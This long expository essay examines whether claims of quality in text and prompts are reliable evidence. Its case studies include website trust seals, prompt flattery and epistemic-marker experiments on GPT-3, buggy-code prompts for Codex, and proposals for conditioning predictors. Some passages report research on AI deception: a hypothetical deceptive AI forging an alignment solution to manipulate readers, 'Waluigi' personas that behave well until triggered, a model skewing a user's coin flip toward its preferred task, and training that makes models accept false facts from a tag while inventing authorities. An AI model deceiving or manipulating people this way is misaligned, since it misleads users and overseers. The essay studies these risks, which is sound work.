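Annual reports also contain financial figures. Outside auditors examine these, and executives who knowingly sign false ones risk prosecution. Nobody audits the word "ethical", so a reader can reasonably trust the revenue figure and ignore the adjective, although both come from the same management in the same document.

Scientific journals print truth claims too. Vinkers and colleagues end their article with a declaration by Vinkers that it is "an honest, accurate, and transparent account of the study being reported". A horror story could use the same phrase, but the context here is different. Vinkers takes responsibility for the declaration under his own name, and a false one could end his career. The article gives his employer and e-mail address, an editor and reviewers have read it, and anyone can search the same public database and repeat the count.

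The *BMJ*, which published the article, asks for this declaration with its research papers. The declaration therefore distinguishes *BMJ* papers from most of the web, where hardly anybody writes it, but not the better *BMJ* papers from the worse ones. Editorial review also leaves many errors in place, as the 42% replication rate suggests, though a failed replication doesn't prove the original result was wrong.

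Someone who lies in a statement signed "under penalty of perjury" commits a crime, so signing is riskier for a liar than for an honest witness, which is Spence's condition for an informative signal. The penalty deters only liars who think they may be caught, and opposing sides in a lawsuit regularly swear to incompatible accounts. The phrase also appears in courtroom novels, where using it carries no legal risk.

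The website seals that Edelman studied differed in how strictly they checked applicants. TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants reported about themselves. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required a change in response to any of them. Its competitor BBBOnline admitted only firms that belonged to a local Better Business Bureau, an association that handles complaints about firms, and had a satisfactory record of dealing with complaints. Of the 287 sites in the sample with BBBOnline's seal, 3 (1.0%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it. With only three untrustworthy sites, this difference could be chance. Among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, Edelman estimated that those with BBBOnline's seal were less trustworthy than those without it, but this result was not statistically significant either.

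BBBOnline's careful checking was also slow. It reported 631 certificates in all, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed the programme to new ones. TRUSTe had 1,554 certified sites by January 2006, and 3.4% of them were untrustworthy by the ratings that Edelman used. None of the 28 sites on its list in January 1998 was untrustworthy, although he had to judge them by their later behaviour. He suggests that reputable founders gave the seal its good name, and that less scrupulous sites then joined to profit from it. Any phrase that readers trust can become less reliable in the same way, and a pretraining corpus that spans decades will contain uses of it from before and after the change.

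### Measuring a claim across a whole corpus

All of these studies relied on existing records of quality, which came from publisher ratings, debt collection or repeated experiments. Most pages in a pretraining corpus have no such record, so anyone who wanted to estimate the likelihood ratio of "by a leading expert" would have to create one. The first step would be to sort the uses of the phrase, since it can appear in a byline, a quotation from someone else's advertisement or a joke about experts.

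The next step would be to sample pages with the claim and pages without it, delete the claim, and have people who don't know which pages had it check the main statements. With 500 pages in each sample, the margin of error would be about four percentage points if 33% of the pages were reliable, which is small enough to distinguish that share from 20%. Researchers would need samples of that size for each genre as well as for the whole corpus, because pages with the claim can be more reliable than pages without it in every genre but less reliable overall.

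They would also have to count duplicates. If 400 websites carry the same sales page, a model may train on it 400 times unless the developers have removed the copies. The result would hold only for one corpus after one set of filters. The checkers would need a rule for fiction, whose statements are neither accurate nor mistaken but are no use to someone who asked for a true account.

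## What proposals for conditioning predictors say about such claims

The kind of text a phrase accompanied in the corpus matters most to people who hope to get valuable work from a predictor by describing that work in a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues, who examined this approach in detail, propose having a model predict the most useful text that people might write. Their main example is research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A good predictor given the opening of an excellent paper should continue it with equally good text. The researchers want the model to predict human authors in particular, because a model that imitates another AI system might reproduce whatever is dangerous about it.

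The prompter then has to write an opening that appears in excellent papers but not in poor ones, and the obvious thing to try is a title that promises excellence.

### A title that promises a solution

Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and had it pick the most probable token at every step. The model wrote that there is no single solution, and recommended defining the system's goals and then developing a framework for its behaviour. The researchers think this was a fair prediction, because a paper with that title would at the time probably have discussed only what a solution might involve.

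They then put "ARC Technical Report:" in front of the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the problem. This time the model wrote an introduction that announced a full solution and listed what the report would cover, including principles and strategies for building beneficial AI.

Adding an institution's name changed the forecast when the boast alone had not, which fits the idea that an affiliation is better evidence than a superlative. But the sample contains none of the promised principles, so ARC's name may have selected more confident papers without selecting better ones. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about all observation conditionals. They had obtained a forecast of an article that claims to solve alignment, but could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt at a solution.

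The evidence is also thin. There is only one sample per title, though each was a first attempt and not the best of many. In an earlier version of the demonstration, Hubinger and colleagues added a future date instead of ARC's name, but they dropped the date when further tests convinced them that its effect wasn't clearly real. Text-davinci-003 was also not a pure predictor, because OpenAI had trained it further on human ratings, which could explain both the modest reply and the obliging one. They tried some of these prompts on the base model davinci as well, which tended to repeat itself or recite memorised text. Their impression was that it, too, did not treat the title as a sign of a real solution.

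### A textbook or an April Fools' joke

"The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" is their example of a title that could go badly wrong. It would suit a serious prompt, but also an April Fools' joke on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI alignment. A joke is especially likely if the model predicts documents from the present, because no definitive textbook exists yet and someone who posts one today is probably not serious.

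Dating the textbook 2050 probably wouldn't avoid this problem, because pages in today's corpus that carry that date are almost always fiction or speculation. Hubinger and colleagues asked text-davinci-002, a closely related model, to judge whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But its judgments were erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of Democratic success in the midterm elections even when the date was an odd-numbered year, which has no midterms. Hubinger and colleagues conclude only weakly that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction.

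Their main remedy is to condition on more observations. The prompt could show the textbook still online on several days, none of them April 1. It could also include detailed technical analysis by other people, news reports from reliable outlets, and testimonials from alignment researchers with verifiable cryptographic signatures.

Some invented numbers show why this should work. Suppose that the title alone makes a joke 100 times as likely as a real textbook. If only a tenth of such jokes would appear on a day other than April 1, seeing another publication date cuts the odds to 10 to 1. If half of real textbooks but only one joke in 500 would attract detailed independent reviews, finding such reviews makes a real textbook 25 times as likely as a joke. The odds changed because of evidence that a joker would seldom bother to produce, not because of the word "definitive".

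The prompter has to produce these reviews and signatures. A detailed two-page review of a textbook that doesn't exist is hard to write well, and a prompter without the researchers' private keys cannot make a valid signature. Typing "the signatures have been checked" instead is just another quality claim. Hubinger and colleagues mostly set this problem aside by assuming that future users will be able to condition on nearly any observation. They acknowledge that some things, such as the factors of a very large number, are much easier to check than to produce, and that a capable model could use this to recognise an artificial prompt. Such a model might then continue with whatever people usually put in longer prompts instead of the textbook.

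Hubinger and colleagues also propose labeling each training document with its date and web address, which researchers have since tried. If the label gives a reputable site's address, a parody from another site no longer fits. Developers would have to keep false labels out of the training data, but a prompter could later use an invented one, because the model would have learned what labels mean only from its training. They expect these measures to largely solve the problem of fiction in the long run.

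### When every honest explanation is improbable

They worry more about conditions that are very unlikely to arise genuinely. A predictor has to explain whatever the prompt shows, and the best explanation may be one the prompter never considered. Their example is a prompt that shows Evan Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might infer that he went home to his family, while one that knows he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there was an earthquake.

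Very high quality can itself be evidence that an AI wrote a text. In 1990, a record of an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. As AI systems improve, a prompt that insists on extraordinary work becomes more likely to select text by an AI. Hubinger and colleagues fear that if a prompt describes a complete solution to alignment that appears within a year, the most likely author could be a deceptive AI that published a false solution to manipulate its readers.

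They assume that a powerful enough AI could fake any observation, so adding observations helps rule out jokes but not AI deception. The table continues the invented example and also assumes that AI deception is at first a tenth as likely as a real textbook. In the example, half of the real textbooks that have reviews also have signed testimonials, only one joke in 100 does, and the deceptive AI always supplies everything.

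| What the prompt shows | Real textbook | Joke | Deception by an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 1% | 99% | 0.1% |
| Also posted on a day other than April 1 | 9% | 90% | 1% |
| Also detailed independent reviews | 81% | 3% | 16% |
| Also signed testimonials | 71% | 0.1% | 29% |

Adding testimonials to the prompt makes things worse. By then the prompt has ruled out nearly all jokes, and a perfect forger is more likely than an honest author to have every document in order. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a floor on probability. Once a condition is less probable than the existence of an AI that could forge it, we should expect the model to predict that AI's output.

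The paper makes this argument about ideal predictors and does not show a real model reasoning this way. Its closest evidence is an essay on the future of AI by text-davinci-002, which ended by stating that "an AI writer" had written it. When prompted for the author's name at the top of the essay instead, the model gave "Sophia". The paper notes that further training might have biased this model towards calling itself an AI.

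Hubinger and colleagues consider prompts with news that some technique has solved alignment. If the model assigns the technique some chance of working, the news should raise that probability. If the model assigns it no chance, the news instead raises the probability of mistakes or manipulation. The same reasoning applies to everyday quality claims. "The following account is accurate" might help before a question about an obscure drug interaction, where the model assigns no answer a high probability. Before the statement that a sliced onion in the sock cures colds, it mostly indicates that the writer is insisting on something false.

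One of their recommendations, to ask for less, is easy to try. A prompter can list conditions from most to least probable, measure output quality for each in turn, and stop when it no longer improves. Going further adds risk and cannot draw out ability that the model lacks. For bylines, this means testing "by a physician" before "by the world's foremost physician" and keeping the plainer one unless the grander one does measurably better.

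### Flattering a character

People who want answers often describe a character in the prompt instead of a document. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a March 2023 LessWrong essay, gives a typical example. Alice sits in the Bodleian Library in Oxford. She is smart, honest, helpful and harmless, has instant access to an encyclopaedia, and never repeats common misconceptions. Bob asks her for the capital of France, and the model writes her reply.

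The essay calls such descriptions flattery and says they usually work better than the bare question because, on the internet, a reply is more likely to be correct when the preceding text describes the speaker as smart and honest. A particular kind of flattery helps if and only if characters who receive it give better answers. This is the same likelihood ratio as before, applied to characters instead of pages.

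The author then introduces Jane, who has an IQ of 9000 and a computer of unlimited power, and is perfectly honest. No truthful narrator would describe anyone like this, so the text is probably fiction, and geniuses in bad fiction make stupid mistakes whenever the plot needs them. The author treats Alice and Jane as mixtures of a really smart character and a "Hollywood-smart" one, with more of the second in Jane. Suppose a really smart character answers some hard question correctly 80% of the time and a Hollywood-smart one 20%. If Alice is 70% likely to be really smart and Jane 10%, Alice answers correctly 62% of the time and Jane 26%. If the question alone gets a correct answer 50% of the time, moderate flattery raises accuracy and extravagant flattery lowers it.

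The argument that "9000 IQ" makes fiction more likely is convincing, but whether fiction makes wrong answers more likely depends on the question. Characters in bad films may build impossible machines, but they know the capital of France, because the scriptwriter knows it and has no reason to get it wrong. The author's stronger example is a blueprint, which Jane is less likely to recite correctly because a writer can call a character a genius without knowing what a genius would know.

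Marks and colleagues make a related distinction about a character who states that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not have known the boiling point. Flattery can only help with the first kind of mistake, where the model has the right answer but predicts a speaker who would get it wrong. If the model doesn't have the answer, describing a cleverer speaker will only change how the speaker sounds.

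The premise that internet text determines how a model responds to a prompt is also hard to apply. Hardly any page describes a woman in the Bodleian with an encyclopaedia in her head, so the model has to extrapolate from similar descriptions, and nobody can look up how it will do so. The relevant pages have also changed since 2023, when conversations with helpful AI assistants were rare. One reader of the essay objected that models would behave differently after training on more of them. Documents that list an assistant's virtues and continue with questions and answers are now common, and they may well be more accurate than the films. The essay doesn't measure the effect of flattery, so its claims that Alice beats the bare question and that Jane does worse are predictions.

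### A guarantee for the guarantee

If Jane seems fictional, the prompter could say that she isn't. The essay includes a preface that declares the story "super-duper definitely 100% true and factual". This makes Jane credible only if the preface is credible, and the preface is part of the same text. Another sentence vouching for the preface would have the same problem.

The essay borrows an idea from the philosopher Jacques Derrida, who wrote that there is no outside-text. It interprets outside-text as the parts of a book, such as the blurb and the preface, that readers are supposed to take as reliable information about the rest, and it reads Derrida as saying that even these are open to interpretation. The title page of *Robinson Crusoe* and the opening caption of *Fargo* are good examples, since both look like information about the work but are part of the fiction.

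The argument shows that no sentence can guarantee its own truth. A preface, like any other claim, can still help if it is more common in factual writing than in fiction, but this one sounds childish and may not meet that condition. In Jane's case, even a sober preface would have to overcome strong odds that the text is fiction. If a text about someone with an IQ of 9000 is 999 times as likely to be fiction as fact, a preface that is five times as common in factual writing still leaves fiction about 200 times as likely.

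### Rules that suggest their own violation

The essay is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi, and is mainly about behaviour more than accuracy. The author claims that training or prompting a model to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out, partly because rules tend to appear where people break them. A forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that somebody has been discussing them. Similarly, a prompt stressing that Alice never lies might suggest a story in which she does.

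The author also conjectured that in a long conversation the bad character would eventually take over, because a single bad act reveals it and good behaviour doesn't rule it out. A commenter replied with a toy example in which Luigi always says A, Waluigi says A or B with equal chance, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each A doubles the odds in favour of Luigi, so after ten As the chance of Waluigi is 1 in 1,025. At the start, the chance that a B will ever come is 50%, the same as the chance that the character is Waluigi.

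Others defended the conjecture by noting that a model sees only a limited stretch of text. If it can see ten outputs, its probability for Waluigi never falls below 1 in 1,025, so it will eventually output a B. The author accepted the criticism of the mathematics and conceded that the change isn't inevitable even with limited memory, because a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever. The defence also weakens quickly as the visible stretch grows, since with 100 outputs the minimum probability is below 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. The author's better reply was that the remaining Waluigis are the ones who pretend perfectly until something triggers them, so good behaviour is no evidence against them.

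These concessions don't affect the argument about flattery, which depends only on the mixture of characters, not the takeover. The toy example also supports a practical alternative to describing Alice as honest, which is to include a few correct answers from her earlier in the text. Those answers are evidence that she is reliable, as long as unreliable speakers would sometimes have got them wrong.

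### A token that means "true"

Another comment under the essay proposes a way around the regress. Developers could create a special token that appears nowhere on the internet, so no advertiser or novelist has used it, and put it before a large amount of training text that they know to be true. Users would then add the token to their prompts to get true statements. Companies can also prevent other people from using such tokens. A different commenter noted that ChatGPT removes text resembling its special tokens from users' messages.

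The commenter who proposed the idea also saw its main difficulty, which is that the token would have to work on questions harder than any in the training text, such as whether a certain design for tiny robots would kill everyone if someone built it. Two rules fit the training text about equally well: the token could come before statements that are true, or before statements that the developers' fact-checkers would accept. The rules give the same result where the checkers are right. Where the checkers have accepted a popular error, the second rule predicts the text better, so training if anything favours it. The checkers don't know the answer to the robot question, so a model that had learned the second rule would produce whatever would convince them. Researchers call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, and the example of the diamond in the vault comes from their work on it.

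Another commenter suggested that the model would come to represent the token much like other claims of truthfulness, including false ones, and that a suspicious enough story could still override it. Yet another pointed out that the evidence fits many rules besides "always true", such as "true until the moment for a clever lie".

The commenters worry mostly about knowledge beyond what any human has. One of them argued that a model needs no special insight to predict a human-level speaker who says what she believes, since the corpus already contains many people who do. For questions that competent people can check, a token that means "competent people accepted this" would be very useful. Unlike the word "true" on a web page, it would also have a known issuer.

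The essay's author was enthusiastic about the token and thought that if training could make a model treat some text as undoubtedly true, that would solve a big part of the alignment problem. A reader answered that this could equally be a disaster, since whoever controlled the token could make the model accept anything.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, have since built something close to what that reader feared. They wanted models that accept a false statement on command, so that researchers can test, for instance, how a model behaves when it does not suspect it is being tested. They generated about ten thousand false facts and had a language model write several hundred documents for each, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat it as true. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on these documents, each placed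 after a tag containing its fact. They also included some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

They then put new false facts in the tag and asked about them. They counted an answer only if it relied on the false fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source. The original model gave such answers 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The trained model sometimes invented authorities to support the false fact and dismissed the truth as outdated. Words such as "false" or "wrong" appeared clearly in a readout of the original model's internal activations but were almost absent from the trained model's.

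The effect has limits. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower on two public collections of false statements. When a user challenged the answer twice, the second time by citing authoritative sources, the model backed down more often than models trained on thousands of documents about that one fact. The effect was also weaker on events after the model's original training data ended, which the model more often attributed to the prompt.

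So developers can produce something like outside-text, although the preface about Jane can't. The tag works because the training documents that used it always agreed with its contents, much as the random strings in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues gained influence from their record. But the tag solves an easier problem than the truth token, because the prompter supplies the statement and the model goes along with it whether or not it is true. With a truth token, the model would have to come up with a true statement itself, and training it to agree with a tag gives it no practice at that.

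Stating that a text is reliable or unreliable has much less effect than a consistent record, at least on what a model learns. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports training models on documents about false facts, each with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The models could easily recognise the notice when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. Training still made them more likely to accept the facts, and the warnings reduced the effect only for the most far-fetched ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had seen a milder case, in which their model absorbed some of the statements tagged as unreliable even though doing so could only hurt its answers. If models learn false statements from text that is labelled as false, labelling text as true probably makes little difference either.

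### Predictors and players of characters

The arguments about textbooks, Jane and deceptive AIs all treat the model as a predictor of documents. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that many models still work this way after further training, because that training could act like a very long prompt. Each training example would be evidence about what kind of text the model is predicting, and the model would use that evidence in its later predictions.

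Marks and colleagues, who build on that work, find this too strong, though some of their evidence supports it. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual layout of a conversation, it continued as if the request were a line in the source file of a programmer's notebook, as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. It would presumably also treat a quality claim typed this way as part of a document.

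Other results don't fit the view that a model is purely a forecaster. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message saying that a coin flip would decide whether the model was asked to solve a probability puzzle, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, or to write a program for poisoning a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model finish the user's sentence. When heads meant the puzzle, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave the two sides about equal chances.

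Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary of the same research, expresses confidence that the choice of a character explains an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confidence that it explains everything. If the first claim is right, then "you are honest and never repeat misconceptions" gives a chat model very little new information, because training has already shown it thousands of conversations in which the Assistant tries to be accurate. A base model has had no such training on Alice, so it has to rely mostly on the description.

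## Tests on models trained mainly to predict text

Researchers can test predictions, such as that moderate flattery improves a character's answers while extravagant flattery makes them worse. They take questions with known answers, add a phrase to the prompt, let a base model continue the text, and count how often it answers correctly. Much of the early work used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 in four sizes called, from smallest to largest, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci.

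### Fifty ways to begin an answer

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) tested epistemic markers, phrases that show how sure a speaker is or where the information comes from. The model completed prompts such as "Q: What is the capital of France? A: I think it's". The researchers tried 50 such openings on the same questions.

Of the 50 phrases, 31 express some doubt or distance, such as "Maybe it's" or "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Another 18 express certainty, such as "Undoubtedly it's", and the last is a plain "It's". Some of the confident ones contain a factive verb, such as "know" or "realize", which, unlike "believe", presupposes that what follows it is true.

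The researchers took 200 questions each from TriviaQA (a standard set of trivia questions), Natural Questions (queries typed into Google) and an archive of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and added 53 questions about capital cities. They kept only questions with a one-word answer in the model's vocabulary, and counted a reply as correct if its first ten tokens contained the answer.

Davinci was right 47% of the time on average after a doubtful opening and 40% after a confident one, and the doubtful openings did better on every question set. The gap was widest for capitals, at 17 points. There, "We realize it's" led to the right city only 14% of the time, while many other openings did so every time. Some of the results on TriviaQA were:

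| Opening | Correct answers (Davinci, TriviaQA) |
|---|---|
| "Online says it's" | 66% |
| None (the question alone) | 63% |
| "Wikipedia confirms it's" | 60% |
| "We can see in the textbook that it's" | 57% |
| "I would need to double check but maybe it's" | 56% |
| "Rumor says it's" | 55% |
| "I'm certain it's" | 42% |

Adding "I'm certain it's" to the prompt led to 41 fewer right answers out of 200 than adding nothing. Wording that presented the answer as a rumour did better than wording that expressed certainty, which is hard to explain if such phrases work by selecting more reliable text.

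Openings that indicated where the information came from did better than the others on three of the four question sets, even though the researchers had made up the attributions. On Natural Questions, the seven openings that gave higher accuracy than the question alone all named Wikipedia or the internet, and the best raised accuracy from 28% to 34%.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on five more models. Ada, Babbage and Curie are base models like Davinci, while text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 were further trained to follow instructions. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

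| Model | Advantage of doubtful over confident openings | Advantage of avoiding factive verbs | Advantage of indicating where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | −1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Babbage | 1.5 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Curie | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Davinci | 7.6 | 12.1 | 1.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | 5.3 | 8.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 2.1 |

Ada was right less than a tenth of the time whatever the opening, so its figures show little about the effect of openings. Every other model was right more often after doubtful openings than after confident ones, but the size of the gap varied. GPT-4 was right 82% of the time after doubtful openings and 79% after confident ones.

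### What the averages mix together

The main comparison between doubt and certainty is complicated by other differences between the two groups of openings. Eight of the 31 doubtful openings name Wikipedia or the internet, and these include most of the best performers. Few readers would call "Wikipedia says it's" an expression of doubt. Of the 18 confident openings, 11 have a factive construction, and Zhou and colleagues found that these account for the confident group's poor performance.

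An opening such as "We realize it's" may do badly because people often use those words to start an apology or a concession, as in "We realize it's been a long wait", rather than because of anything to do with certainty. A model that continues that way will not name a capital within ten tokens, which is scored as a wrong answer.

Comparisons of single openings that differ mainly in confidence gave mixed results. On TriviaQA, Davinci scored 14 points lower after "I'm certain it's" than after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". But pooled across all six models and all four question sets, the score was 38.5% after "I am 100% sure it's" and 38.7% after the double-checking opening. On the *Jeopardy!* questions, "With 100% confidence it's" and "Undoubtedly it's" were among Davinci's ten best openings.

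The samples are also small. With 200 questions, the score for one opening has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, and on TriviaQA "Online says it's" scored seven questions higher than the question alone. Averages over many openings are more reliable, but they mix different kinds of opening.

Davinci did worse with most of the 50 openings than with the question alone. Only one opening improved its score on TriviaQA, and none did on *Jeopardy!*. None could improve its score on capitals, because it already answered every question correctly without an opening. Across all six models, six openings were significantly better than the question alone, and the six highest-scoring openings all named Wikipedia or the internet.

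A smaller experiment suggests that putting any phrase before the answer lowers accuracy. The researchers used 50 worked examples to teach GPT-3 to add a phrase itself, then asked it 100 trivia questions. It got 63% right when the phrase came before the answer ("I think it's Paris"), 80% when it came after ("Paris. I think"), and 78% with no phrase. Confident phrases before the answer did better than doubtful ones, 67% to 59%, the reverse of the main result.

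None of the 50 openings claims that the speaker is an expert. The closest is perhaps "Our lab has shown it's", which was not among the ten best in the pooled results, while "I'm not an expert but maybe it's" was. This is suggestive, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of expertise, because "shown" also presupposes that what follows is true and "maybe" does not.

### The explanation from the corpus

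Zhou and colleagues first ruled out one explanation for why a model would do worse after a confident phrase, that some openings are rarer or odder than others. They measured how unlikely each opening was under the model and found almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03).

They then counted phrases in the Stack Exchange portion of the Pile, a public pretraining corpus. Stack Exchange is a group of question-and-answer websites. Phrases of certainty were more common in questions, and phrases of doubt were more common in answers. They propose as an explanation that confident phrases resemble the writing of people who need help, while doubtful ones resemble the writing of people who give it. The table breaks down their totals in occurrences per million words.

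| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| All phrases of certainty | 280 | 104 |
| "I know" | 245 | 69 |
| The other phrases of certainty | 34 | 35 |
| All phrases of doubt | 222 | 436 |
| "I think" | 162 | 303 |
| The other phrases of doubt | 60 | 134 |

Phrases of doubt are about twice as common in answers as in questions, whether or not "I think" is counted, which supports the part of the explanation about doubt. The part about certainty depends on "I know", which by itself isn't among the 50 openings. Without "I know", phrases of certainty are equally common in questions and answers. "It must be" is nearly twice as common in answers.

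A sample of the posts helps to explain why confident words need not indicate knowledge. In questions, people often wrote "I'm sure" to admit that they were missing something, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", or to rule out one cause of a problem. In answers, "I think" was often a polite way to correct someone ("I think this should work for you"), so the person who wrote it may well have been the one who knew.

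The counts still don't give a likelihood ratio for correct text. They compare questions with answers, and nobody checked whether answers containing "I think" were more accurate than answers without it. The experiment's prompts also marked the start of the answer with "A:", so the model already had strong evidence that an answer was coming. "I think" could therefore add information only about what kind of answer it would be, which the counts don't measure. The counts make the explanation plausible, but a correlation in one part of one corpus doesn't establish what caused the results.

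Doubtful openings led to more right answers, but Davinci didn't give those answers higher probabilities. When it got a TriviaQA question right, it gave the correct answer a slightly lower probability after doubtful openings (53%) than after confident ones (55%). After doubtful openings, it also spread the remaining probability more evenly over other answers.

### One hundred per cent sure

The researchers also put numbers from 0% to 100% into the openings, as in "I'm 90% sure it's". They tested seven wordings on 50 questions from each set. Accuracy usually peaked when the stated confidence was between 70% and 90%, then fell at 100%. In 21 of 28 combinations of wording and question set, the model gave the correct answer a lower probability at 100% than at 90%. The stated confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. On TriviaQA, "I'm 90% sure it's" led to the right answer 57% of the time.

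This looks like the pattern where stronger claims are weaker evidence. A writer who claims to be 90% sure has thought about being wrong, while "100%" is often just emphasis. Zhou and colleagues read 100 uses of "100%" outside code, sampled from questions and answers in the Pile. Of these, 44 were negated, and half of those expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Only three stated that the writer was 100% certain of something.

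The negations are a weaker explanation than they first seem, because the prompt contained "I'm 100% sure", without the "not". A good predictor should therefore rely on what follows the phrase when it isn't negated, and three examples are too few to establish what that is. The sample does show that literal claims of complete certainty are rare in such text, which leaves the model with less to learn from.

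### The masterful translator

Some of the popularity of flattering prompts goes back to *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, an early exploration of GPT-3 by Reynolds and McDonell (2021). They gave the model a French sentence followed by "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". They compared this with OpenAI's own prompts and with a bare layout that had "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation.

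| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's prompt without examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's prompt with ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" only | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Masterful translator | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The prompt describing a masterful translator easily beat OpenAI's prompt without examples, but so did a bare layout of two words and two colons. The translator prompt scored three points higher than the bare layout on one model and slightly lower on the other. Reynolds and McDonell did not test a translator prompt that left out the claims of being masterful and flawless, so their results don't show whether the praise had any effect.

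They attribute the result mostly to ambiguity in OpenAI's prompt. GPT-3 often didn't attempt a translation. It continued with another French sentence, or with blanks and underscores as in a student exercise. Both of their prompts make English the only natural continuation. Describing the translator as merely competent would presumably have had the same effect, because the sentence about the translator establishes the task whatever adjective it contains.

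They also asked GPT-3 to choose its own expert. Their prompt was the start of a story about an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person most qualified to answer a question, living or dead, real or fictional. The question was what humankind should do to ensure that advanced AI is aligned. In GPT-3's continuation, the machine named Elon Musk, to the surprise of the narrator, who had expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. This is a single output, but it is consistent with a model predicting a story, because a writer who needs an expert's name is likely to choose one that readers will recognise.

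### Good code and instructions to write good code

Programs make it easier to compare a claim of quality with a demonstration of it, because anyone can run them to see whether they work. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, still by predicting the next token. The largest version, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems on the first try.

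In one test, researchers gave Codex examples of code before a new problem. Some prompts contained sound code, and others contained code with subtle bugs, such as a loop that stops one step too early. Such bugs usually produce a wrong result without an error message. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the sound ones, and this gap grew with the size of the model. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped a little but left most of the gap.

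This is what one would expect from a model that predicts documents. A file that already contains mistakes probably comes from someone who makes them, so the most likely continuation contains more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful programmers put bugs in 5% of their functions and careless ones in 50%. A single buggy function then divides the odds that the author is careful by ten. If a comment asking for correct code were twice as common in careful programmers' files as in careless ones', it would only bring the odds back to a fifth of their original value. Five correct functions would multiply the odds by about 25.

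Chen and colleagues discuss a different explanation, that the model performs badly on strange input, as an image classifier does on a blurred photograph. They think this is unlikely to be a large factor because GitHub has plenty of poor code and they chose common kinds of bugs. Codex also wrote worse code with no examples in the prompt than with good ones. Strange input can't easily explain that difference, which suggests that the good examples brought out an ability that the problem alone did not.

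McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, report that larger Codex models wrote more correct code even after buggy examples. The gap grew because they improved even more after sound examples. Larger models were better at using whatever evidence of quality the prompt contained. The trend may not hold for today's models, since McKenzie and colleagues also report that performance on 7 of their 11 prize-winning tasks turned upward again in a larger series of models.

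### Completing a program that already contains a bug

In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) later tested similar models with a bug in the function that the model had to finish. They took working solutions to programming problems, reversed one operator near the beginning (a plus into a minus, for example), and had models write the rest. In one example, the function should detect whether a bank balance ever falls below zero, but the altered line subtracts each deposit instead of adding it. The researchers built 1,896 such cases, and a further set from real submissions to programming contests.

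They tested four models with 350 million to 6 billion parameters. The figures are the share of completed programs that passed all the tests, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

| What the model had to work with | Altered solutions | Real contest submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Description and a correct beginning | 41.1–54.9% | 24.1–37.8% |
| Description and a buggy beginning | 0.5–3.1% | 1.2–4.3% |
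| Description only | 3.9–9.3% | 2.9–8.6% |

The models did worse when given a buggy beginning than when given no beginning at all. Dinh and colleagues examined the failures of the best model and found that in 90% of the cases, its common completions were the same as they had been after the correct beginning. It continued as if the bug weren't there, so even a sound ending left the program faulty. The model failed by responding too little to the evidence of poor quality, whereas Codex had responded to such evidence as if imitating a careless programmer.

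The test's design also contributed to the size of the drop. It included only cases in which the altered beginning made the original ending fail, so a model could pass only by working around the mistake. When another model first found and rewrote the most suspicious line, the best model's pass rate on the altered solutions rose from 3.1% to 24.9%. The same procedure lowered its pass rate from 54.9% to 49.6% when the beginning was correct.

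In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) tested models on 16,899 one-line bugs from open-source Java projects, each paired with the line a programmer later wrote to fix it. They gave each model the code above the line, had it generate five continuations, and checked whether any exactly matched the bug or the fix. The models included three sizes of StarCoder2, a family trained on a public corpus of code, and the base version of SmolLM3, which Hugging Face released in 2025.

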